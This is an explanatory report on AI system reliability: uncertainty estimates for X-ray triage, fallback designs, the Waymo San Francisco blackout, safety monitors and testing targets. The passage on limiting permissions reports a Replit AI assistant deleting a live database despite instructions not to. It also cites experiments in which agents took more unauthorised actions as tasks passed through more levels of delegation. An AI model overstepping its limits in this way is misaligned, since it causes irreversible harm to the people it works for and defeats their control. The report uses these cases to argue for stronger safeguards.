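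2. For each scan, it calculates a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had a collapsed lung and the model gave that a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 950th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.70.
4. For a new scan, it puts into the set every diagnosis with a strangeness score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 85% to "collapsed" and 15% to "normal", the set contains only "collapsed". If it gives 60% and 40%, the set contains both, and the hospital can refer the scan to a radiologist.

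The guarantee holds because, if the new scan is drawn from the same source as the other 999, the strangeness score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. In 950 of those ranks, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis. With *n* other scans and a permitted miss rate of α, the cut-off is their score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

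This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model produces more sets containing both diagnoses. A supplier should therefore report how many sets contain a single diagnosis, because a system that always listed both would always include the correct one but would be useless.

Statisticians call the share of sets that contain the truth "coverage", but the same word also describes how many cases a system answers, so "capture rate" is clearer here. The guarantee applies to the average capture rate over all patients, and this average can hide serious problems.

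Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung. The sets could omit "collapsed" for all 50, include "normal" for everyone else, and still have a capture rate of 95%. The hospital can prevent this by choosing a separate cut-off for each diagnosis. The same problem arises with subgroups. If 50 of the 1,000 patients have chest implants, the capture rate could be 38% for them and 98% for everyone else, and still average 95%. On the heart ward, where 40% of patients have implants, the average would fall to 74%.

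Separate cut-offs for subgroups help only if the hospital has recorded who belongs to each subgroup and has enough confirmed cases in each one. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 cases in the group. With exactly 19, the cut-off is the strangest score among them, so most sets may contain both diagnoses. The guarantee also no longer holds if a new scanner makes future scans unlike the calibration scans, because a new scan is then not equally likely to have each rank.

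The guarantee also stops applying to the remaining cases once the hospital refers some of them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain both diagnoses and the hospital refers those patients. A set with both diagnoses always contains the correct one, so if the capture rate is exactly 95%, all 50 misses are among the other 600 patients. The error rate among those 600 is 8.3%, not 5%. A hospital that wants to limit errors among the cases it accepts should measure that rate with a risk–coverage curve.

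### Inputs unlike the training data

A confidence score may be least trustworthy on unfamiliar images. A program that chooses between "collapsed" and "normal" gives the two options probabilities that add up to 100%, even for an X-ray of a foot, because it has no option for "neither".

A model's confidence can rise when an input is unlike its training data. The earlier two-input program reported a collapsed lung when 3*a* − 2*b* was above zero. Many models convert such a score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)). At *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the score is 1 and the probability of a collapsed lung is 73%. If a metal implant raised *a* to 3, far beyond anything in training, the score would be 8.2 and the probability 99.97%.

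*Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra) therefore distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity, such as a blurred image, and retaking the image may resolve it. Model uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training, so retaking the image will not help. One way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several models and see where they disagree. This fails when the models share a gap in their training, as in the earlier example of common-cause failure.

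Other methods check the input before anyone relies on the output. Out-of-distribution detection measures how far a new image lies from the training images, often by comparing the network's internal values rather than the pixels. Engineers choose the distance that triggers an alert. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. It raises 67 alerts, of which 18 are correct and 49 are false. Some of the 18 unfamiliar scans would have received the right diagnosis anyway. The detector may also miss a scan that looks ordinary overall but differs in the one detail that matters for the diagnosis.

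Roozbeh Jafari of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a different kind of warning at a symposium covered in the National Academies' *Trustworthiness and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His team builds equations for blood flow into its blood-pressure model, and readings that depart from the expected pattern help show when not to trust the result. This works only where the physics is well understood.

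These warnings also need testing on unusual patients. Matthew Rosen of Harvard Medical School, whose group uses AI to improve images from portable scanners, told the symposium that his methods might fail on a patient who had had a large amount of tissue surgically removed. His group had not yet looked at such cases.

Language models can also be most vulnerable on questions that look easy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam before solving them. The ratings identified the hardest tasks, but below that level they barely predicted whether the models would succeed. Adding a misleading detail lowered performance most on tasks that the models had rated easy. This may be partly because a misleading detail cannot lower a model's score on a task it already fails. Even so, a hospital that referred only the questions its model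 rated difficult for human review would have missed many of the errors these details caused.

### What people expect a model to get wrong

When software gives no useful warning, users rely on their own sense of what is difficult. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested how well this works for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, using questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday tasks such as reformatting a list. The researchers also asked people how hard they expected the questions to be.

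The models were generally right less often on questions that people expected to be harder, so those expectations had some value. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely assume that an answer was right. Newer models improved mainly on harder questions and kept making mistakes on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe how a model might correctly add numbers of 50 digits or more and then fail to add 3,913 and 92.

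Later models also declined fewer questions. GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, whereas early models had often produced text that plainly didn't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues found that people checking the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult. Few errors and good checking occurred together only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify.

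*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses these results to raise two separate questions, whether declining to answer is acceptable and whether the person checking can detect a failure. A pharmacist might notice a wrong dose that a patient would miss, so the answers depend on who is using the system.

The participants were mostly non-experts, and none of the models used tools or long reasoning. Later work suggests that the problem with easy questions has shrunk but not disappeared. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from a set of older tests and checked the remaining errors by hand. On several tests, the faulty questions accounted for about 90% of the models' apparent errors, but almost every leading model still made some real mistakes on almost every test. *BrainBench* (2026) contains 100 questions meant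 to be trivial for people, though nobody has measured how people do on them. Eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed the same three questions in every run.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) had much better data on human difficulty. It used 339 maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, each with an official error rate from hundreds of thousands of students. These error rates explained 27% of the question-to-question variation in the models' average accuracy without extended reasoning, but only 18% with it. Part of the fall may come from the models' higher scores, which leave less variation to explain. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got 99.4% of the questions right, missing only about two.

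Error patterns varied widely among less accurate models. Park and colleagues found pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy in which one failed mainly on questions that students found hard, while the other solved the hardest questions and failed on easier ones. A teacher could guess which answers to check for only the first model. Lugoloobi and colleagues saw a similar change within one model. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased, the correlation between a question's difficulty for humans and the classifier's estimate of its difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

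Mathematics may make people and models look more different than they are. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) studied everyday questions about cause and effect, such as whether soup gets colder, and found that changing a single word could cause similar errors in people and models. On most types of question, one small model agreed with individual participants about as well as they agreed with each other. This similarity makes a model's errors easier to predict but harder for people to catch, because a person who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to notice it.

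### Systematic and random errors

The usefulness of a warning also depends on whether a model repeats its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

> error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 1, and a model answers 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. Its average answer is 0.6, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the total error is 0.40, and 60% of it is random. A model that always answers 0 has a total error of 1, none of it random.

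Hägele and colleagues generally ran each question at least 30 times on models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. The tests covered science questions, programming and safety. The random share of the error grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more systematic. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

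Random and systematic errors need different responses. Averaging several answers reduces random error in proportion to the number of answers, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini, but does not reduce systematic error. Disagreement between runs can also warn a user about random errors, but testers have to compare the answers with confirmed results to find systematic ones.

Errors can be systematic even if a person can't see the pattern. If the second X-ray system from the introduction gave exactly the same wrong answers every time someone reran its 50 failed images, its errors would be entirely systematic by this definition, but nobody could say which new patient it would get wrong.

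### When predictability is worth some accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues take from aviation and nuclear power the general principle that engineers should prefer a system whose failures they can anticipate, even if a less predictable one would fail less often. Whether this holds for a hospital depends on what its staff can do with advance warning of a failure.

A less accurate product can be the better choice if staff can tell in advance which cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose one product gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong, all in a recognisable group of 150 patients, while a rival gets only 30 wrong, but with no pattern. If staff send the scans of all 150 patients to a radiologist who is wrong 2% of the time, about three errors remain. Sending the scans of 150 random patients to the same radiologist would reduce the rival's errors only from 30 to 28 or 29.

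The first product loses its advantage if staff recognise too few of the patients in the difficult group. At 60% recognition, it leaves about 42 errors. Recognition has to reach about 72% for it to match the second product, which might be difficult if the hospital's records often leave out implants. At night, with no radiologist available, the first product makes 100 errors and the second makes 30. Even when referral works, patients in the difficult group wait longer for their results.

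The principle is weakest for systems that act without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. Making its failures predictable would help only if the agent could stop in time and someone could take over. If it has to act within a second, a lower error rate may be more useful than a warning.

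Before buying the software, a hospital can test how well its staff can predict the software's errors. It can show them a few hundred past cases without the software's answers and ask which ones they would not give to the software. Comparing their choices with the software's mistakes shows what share of the errors they would have prevented and how many cases they would have had to read themselves.

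## What the system should do when it fails

Even staff who know a system's weak points will miss some of its errors, so a buyer also has to ask what happens after one occurs. A person or a separate program has to detect the failure and contain the damage. A fallback then takes over, followed by a person if the fallback isn't enough. Somebody then has to return the system to normal use. Any of these steps can fail. The right fallback depends mainly on whether the system can stop without hurting anyone.

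### When stopping is harmless

Besides fail-safe and fail-operational designs, engineers use fail-silent designs, in which a system that detects an internal fault produces no output, so that no one acts on a wrong answer. Despite the similar name, this is the opposite of a silent failure, in which a system gives a wrong answer that looks normal.

A triage tool might move scans with suspected collapsed lungs to the top of a radiologist's list. If it stops working, the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, as the hospital did before it bought the tool. An hour of this does little harm if staff notice. But if the tool marks only urgent scans, staff may not notice the failure, because an unmarked scan looks the same whether the tool cleared it or never analyzed it. The tool should therefore mark every scan it analyzes, including the normal ones. It can also send a regular "heartbeat"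 signal to an alarm that sounds when the signal stops. The alarm has to run on separate equipment, or the same crash could disable both.

| Design | What happens after a fault | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-silent | Output stops | A triage tool, if staff can work without it | Nobody notices |
| Fail-safe | The system goes to a harmless state | A factory press that can halt at any point | The state is harmless only in some places |
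| Fail-operational | An essential function continues | A ventilator or a moving car | The backup has the same fault |

A self-driving system can't just shut down on a motorway, because the car would keep rolling without steering or braking commands. Braking to a halt is better, but it is dangerous in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. The car needs enough working sensors, steering and power to reach a suitable place, so it has to be fail-operational for perhaps a minute before it can be fail-safe. Even a parked car may soon become a hazard. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes driverless taxis that ran out of battery in holiday traffic.

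### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sent a request for a remote human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and stood still until the answer came. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

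Such a rule works well when one traffic light fails. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If a blackout raises the rate to 50, the backlog grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer.

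Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. Some lights went out as early as noon. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of which were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. It also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably confused stops with cars.

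**Detection.** The cars generally recognised the dark signals, but Waymo was slow to notice a fleet-wide problem. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the city's emergency services, reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car out of the way. That was more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. One badly placed car doesn't prove that a surge is coming, but Waymo added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals only after the blackout.

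**Containment.** Waymo's suspension of rides stopped new trips but didn't clear stuck cars from the streets. The city received most of its reports about them between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Waymo had started returning some cars to its depots at about 3 pm because its own facilities had also lost power.

A car that stops to avoid a collision can hold up everyone behind it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that in some places robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Someone might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat each car separately.

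**Handover.** Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the time on hold. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car stopped it. Another car fully blocked a street that a fire crew needed, and a dispatcher was still on hold about it 21 minutes after the city first told driverless car companies to avoid the area. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its hotline, according to SFCTA. The cars' and the city's routes to human help had therefore failed for the same reason.

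The city's records don't show how much of the disruption Waymo caused. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it believes busy staff left many unrecorded. It also says the effects of the blackout are hard to separate from those of the stranded cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so connection problems may have made things worse, and hiring more assistants would not help cars that can't reach them.

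Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves and called what happened an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). That seems right about the individual cars, most of which followed a sensible rule. But the rule was part of the design, and it depended on only a few cars needing help at once.

**Recovery.** Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. Besides the new alert, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have more context and send fewer confirmation requests. This fixes the cause of the December backlog, but not the general problem of many cars stopping together. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that in November 2026, several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams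 before Waymo paused its service. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that days later, the company stopped service before another storm arrived. Pausing early makes sense when there is a forecast, but there is rarely one for power cuts or earthquakes.

Making robotaxis stop less often has its own risks. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, even after the company had taken corrective action. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the recent incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engineers need to test for stopping too readily, which can block an ambulance, as well as for continuing too readily, which can injure a road worker.

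### A simple backup and a monitor

Engineers can build a dependable fallback by pairing a complex component, such as a neural network controlling a vehicle, with a simple, well-tested backup and a monitor that switches between them. They call this design a simplex architecture. They don't have to prove that the network always chooses well, because the vehicle stays safe as long as the monitor switches in time and the backup works.

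Suppose an AI system steers a shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second. The backup can only brake in a straight line. Its brakes take half a second to engage and then reduce the speed by 5 metres per second every second:

> stopping distance = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 15 metres

If the monitor checks the distance ahead ten times a second, the shuttle travels a metre between checks, so the monitor has to start braking when an obstacle is still 16 metres away. If it waited to see whether the AI system would steer around the obstacle, the shuttle would have too little room to stop. A safe monitor will therefore sometimes interrupt manoeuvres that would have worked, and passengers will feel some unnecessary braking.

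The arrangement can fail in several ways. If the monitor uses the same camera as the AI system, dirt on the lens may hide the obstacle from both. Hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. Control can also switch back and forth if the monitor returns it to the AI system too early, so engineers might require ten seconds of normal readings first.

A simple backup program is hard to build for an AI that reads chest X-rays. A simple program can check that an image shows a chest and is the right way up, but it can't tell whether a lung has collapsed. The backup is usually a radiologist, who is dependable but can only read so many scans an hour.

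### When two checks miss the same case

A hospital might instead use two AI systems and send a patient to a doctor if either one flags a collapsed lung. If each misses 5%, both miss 0.25% when the misses are independent, as in the earlier example. Now suppose that a fifth of each system's misses come from a shared gap in the training data. The shared cause defeats both systems in 1% of cases. Each also misses another 4% for its own reasons, and those misses coincide in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of cases:

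> 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0116, or about 1.16%

The second system still helps a good deal, but more than four times as many patients slip through as the independent calculation suggests. The benefit of a third system depends on whether it has the same weakness:

| Systems, each missing 5% | Missed by all, per 10,000 collapsed lungs |
|---|---|
| Two, independent | 25 |
| Two, with a fifth of misses shared | 116 |
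| Three, all with the same shared cause | About 101 |
| Two with a shared cause, plus an independent third | About 6 |

A supplier can measure the overlap by running both systems on the same confirmed cases, but it needs many cases. Among 200 collapsed lungs, it should expect both systems to miss about two if the joint miss rate is 1.16% and fewer than one if the rate is 0.25%, which is too small a difference to rely on. Among 2,000, it should expect about 23 joint misses at the higher rate and 5 at the lower.

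BrainBench suggests that buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent failures. All eight OpenAI and Anthropic models got the same three of its 100 questions wrong. Even if each model had failed half the questions at random, we would expect fewer than one question that all eight got wrong. Some questions are harder for every model, and that difficulty is a shared cause of failure. A hospital can't use three questions to estimate how often two X-ray programs will miss a problem in the same lung, but they show that the part of failure that models share can be well above zero.

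If a hospital treats agreement between models as a sign that an answer is right, it will get no warning when the models give the same wrong answer, as they did in the medical genetics benchmark.

A second check also adds false alarms. If each system wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients and these mistakes are independent, the two together wrongly flag 9.75%. Doctors then have to deal with those flags as well as the correct ones.

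### Limiting the damage

A timeout limits how long one part of a system waits for another. During the blackout, Waymo's cars stood still until an assistant replied. A two-minute limit would have helped only if the cars had a safe next step, such as turning into a side street. Timeouts can also make an overload worse by triggering retries. If every unanswered request is resent three times, an overloaded server may receive four times its usual load. Pan and colleagues list unlimited retries among the typical failures of AI agents.

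In software, a **circuit breaker** stops sending requests to a failing service and uses the fallback straight away. It might trip after five failures in a row, then send one test request a minute until the service recovers. Waymo's new alert is similar, but it only warns staff, who must still decide what to do. An automatic rule would be faster, but a false alarm could then take hundreds of working cars off the road.

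**Rollback.** Engineers can undo a bad software update by restoring the previous version, and a bad change to a record if they have kept a copy, but nobody can take back an injected drug. Pan and colleagues want agents that work over long periods to record whether each part of their work is recoverable. A hospital should sort an agent's possible actions before installing it, let it take the reversible ones, and require a person's approval for the others.

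Limiting an AI system's permissions is more reliable than telling it what not to do. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Had the assistant's account lacked permission to delete the database, the same mistake would have produced an error message. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior employee's, but treating the agent as untrusted when deciding what it can access. A separate program that the agent can't override should enforce these limits.

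Permissions need particular care when agents delegate work to each other. In experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, unauthorised actions became more common in some hierarchies as tasks passed through more levels, while the agents also completed more of the tasks. Judged by completion rate alone, the longer chains would have looked better.

A system may need a limit on the total effect of its actions as well as on each one. If an airline's agent can refund up to $500 at a time, repeating a mistake 2,000 times could cost $1 million. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop the agent after 40 mistaken refunds of $500. Similarly, in the blackout, a delay that was acceptable for one car became a serious problem for a whole fleet.

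### Why averages hide disasters

These limits mainly make failures less severe, while better training mainly makes them less likely. Both reduce risk, which is the probability of a violation times its expected severity.

In their tests of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks, and another commits a serious one in 1%. Both have a risk of 0.01 and a safety score of 0.99. Over 1,000 tasks, the first might make 40 harmless but forbidden formatting changes, while the second might delete ten databases.

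The scale causes part of the problem, because it counts the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one. A buyer could set the severity of a deleted database at 1,000, but the average would still hide the difference between frequent small losses and a rare one that ruins the business. The average would also be very uncertain, since a test of 1,000 tasks will probably contain no example of a disaster that happens once in 100,000 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't offset a decline in it.

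Averages hide bad cases in the blackout records too. The dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, or about five minutes each on average, but one lasted 53 minutes. Waymo's 96% figure has a similar weakness, because a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away counts the same as one that left after two minutes. SFCTA says Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

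A contract should therefore limit the worst outcomes separately. For the triage tool, it might require that every scan get either an automated reading or an alert to a named person within ten minutes. The hospital can test this by disconnecting the tool during a drill and checking every scan.

### People as the last fallback

Many fallback plans ultimately rely on a person, who needs time to understand the situation. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the remote assistant then needs ten seconds to understand the scene, the car covers another 139 metres. Remote help can work for a stationary car, but a moving car needs a backup that can brake immediately.

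Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars continuously, so they may face an unfamiliar scene with each request. They give advice, which the car's software can reject, and they don't drive. If a car blocks a fire crew, the firefighters first try hand signals and then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can move it. SFMTA says this diverts them from emergency work, and SFCTA reports that Waymo agreed the city relied too much on first responders to remove the company's cars.

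People lose practice when handovers are rare, just as they do when outages are rare. If software hands over one scan in 1,000 and a doctor is responsible for 20 scans a day, the doctor takes over about once every 50 working days. The scans handed over will also tend to be unusually difficult, so drills need to include scans like these as well as routine ones.

Too many alerts can lead staff to miss the real ones. Suppose a monitor produces 200 alerts in a shift and only two are real. A nurse would need ten hours to spend three minutes on each, but would be right 99% of the time by dismissing them all. Adding a more sensitive monitor may then make patients less safe. The hospital should decide how many alerts its staff can investigate properly and count any alert that nobody answers in time as a failure of the whole system.

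A supplier also needs enough people for the busiest hour. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help and how many need it at once. Outsiders can't work this out, because none of the seven companies that answered an inquiry by US Senator Ed Markey disclosed how often their remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office argues that fully driverless cars need far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a person behind the wheel. This is reasonable, since a driver in the car can act without a network connection and has only one car to handle.

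San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with the city, including on the road when the city asks. In a useful rehearsal, much of the fleet would request help within a few minutes while some assistants are offline and the hotline is busy. The company could then measure the longest wait and check whether the cars can get out of the way when nobody answers.

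## How engineers show that a system is reliable enough

A rehearsal shows how well a fallback works on one day. A regulator also has to decide how often the system may fail, and what evidence would show that it fails no more often than that. Engineers at aircraft makers, railways and chemical plants have worked on both questions for decades, and they start by asking how much harm a failure would do.

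### Setting targets by severity

Safety engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), so the tolerable risk for the same aircraft can differ between commercial and military service.

American and European regulators aim for a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each failure that would probably destroy an airliner. They derived this target from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they divided one in ten million by 100 to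 get the target for each. The target is much looser for a failure that only adds to the crew's workload.

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. Each of its four safety integrity levels (SILs) has two numerical ranges. One is for a safety function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown needed at most once a year. The other is for a function that acts often or all the time, such as a train's speed control.

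| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous functions) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

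Converting between the columns requires knowing how often the demand arises. If a shutdown system fails once in 500 demands and the plant needs it once every two years, the plant can expect an accident about once every 1,000 years. Saying that SIL 4 means "one in a billion" leaves out the unit, and for an emergency shutdown the figure is wrong by a factor of at least 10,000.

Experts can be unclear about units too. The National Academies compare an image classifier's 97% accuracy, from a 2019 paper, with a safety requirement of one error in a billion, but don't say a billion of what. The accuracy is per image, but the requirement could be per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a single wrong image were enough to cause an accident, the system could get only one in 36 trillion wrong to meet an hourly requirement. In practice, a car's software compares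 successive images, so one mistake usually does no harm. The gap is enormous in any case, but measuring it requires the unit and a definition of failure.

A system needs more than a low enough failure rate to qualify for a safety integrity level (SIL). An X-ray tool that misses 5% of collapsed lungs fails on one demand in 20, which is within the SIL 1 range, but the standard also prescribes how engineers develop and check the software.

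### How much testing a target requires

Suppose a system has the same small chance *p* of failing on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of a run with no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, testers usually look for the *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The step works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 3,000 trials and no failures, a supplier can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the same claim needs about 4,700 trials.

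A trial counts only if the system could fail on it in the relevant way. If a hospital reads 40 chest X-rays a day and 5% of them show a collapsed lung, it gets two such X-rays a day and would need more than four years to collect 3,000.

Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 340 years for a thousand machines. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving day and night could accumulate those hours in under three and a half years, but all of them would have to run the same software throughout, and somebody would have to notice every failure.

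In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. Software doesn't wear out. A fault is there from the start and causes a failure when the wrong input arrives, so failures are random only because the inputs are. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take, on average, to see one failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the system receives ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second, it would take 1.14 million years. With one input a day and the same test time, it would take 1.3 years, because the system makes far fewer decisions per mission and each can have a higher chance of failure.

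Software that reads scans is closer to the slow system, because a computer can work through years of stored images in days. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers have to know whether each answer is right. For X-rays, the hospital's supply of confirmed diagnoses would limit testing long before computing time did.

A clean record also predicts less than people may expect. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after 1,000 hours without a failure, give the system only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one.

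### Evidence besides testing

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority in any hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about one in 100.

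Independence is also hard to confirm. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Those versions were unreliable enough for joint failures to show up, but testers might see none with more reliable versions. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not include a joint failure, even if that rate were several hundred times what independence implies.

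Process evidence is about how people built the software. It includes independent reviews and records that link each requirement to the code and tests that cover it. Aviation relies heavily on such evidence, which gives an assessor good reason to trust the software more, but nobody has a sound way to calculate how much an extra review should lower the estimated number of failures per hour.

Limiting what a failure can do usually helps more. Suppose a wrong steering command causes a crash only if a separate emergency brake also fails, and the brake fails on one demand in 1,000. To keep crashes below one in a million hours, the steering can give a wrong command no more than once in 1,000 hours. Testers can support that rate with 3,000 hours, or about four months, of driving without a wrong command. They also need to test the brake on 3,000 demands without a failure. The calculation assumes that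 the two systems fail independently, so it no longer holds if one dirty camera can disable both.

Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept lower reliability requirements or stop expecting experiments to prove that systems meet them, and they liked neither option. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards have to suit every case, so they are unlikely to require such a measurement. A developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement was possible.

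### A failure analysis for a triage tool

Testing measures how often a system fails, but engineers also need to work out how it could fail before they decide what to test. In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list each way a system can fail, with its cause, its effect, how someone would detect it, and what would prevent it or limit the harm. Here is part of one for the tool that moves suspected collapsed lungs to the top of a radiologist's list:

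| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks a collapsed lung as normal | A new scanner produces images unlike the training data | The patient waits in the ordinary queue | Radiologists' findings disagree with the marks, or known test cases start to fail | A time limit for reading every scan, whatever its mark |
| The tool marks too many healthy scans as urgent | New exposure settings make the images darker | Real emergencies wait behind false ones | The share of urgent marks jumps | Staff return to order of arrival until the supplier corrects the fault |
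| The tool attaches a result to the wrong patient | Two records share a number | One patient waits while another jumps the queue | A program compares names and birth dates | The program rejects any mismatch and alerts staff |
| A radiologist trusts a wrong "normal" mark | The marks have been right for months | The radiologist reads too quickly and misses the lung as well | Drills include scans with wrong marks | The screen hides "normal" marks until the radiologist records a finding |

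The first two causes are realistic. The National Academies list noisy scans and equipment changes among the main sources of error in medical machine learning, and report that models trained on particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on others.

Many teams rank the rows by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. A wrong-patient error might score 9 × 2 × 4 = 72, and a surge of false alarms 4 × 6 × 3 = 72. As with other risk scores, the product hides the difference in severity. It is safer to deal with the most severe rows first and use the product only to choose among rows of similar severity.

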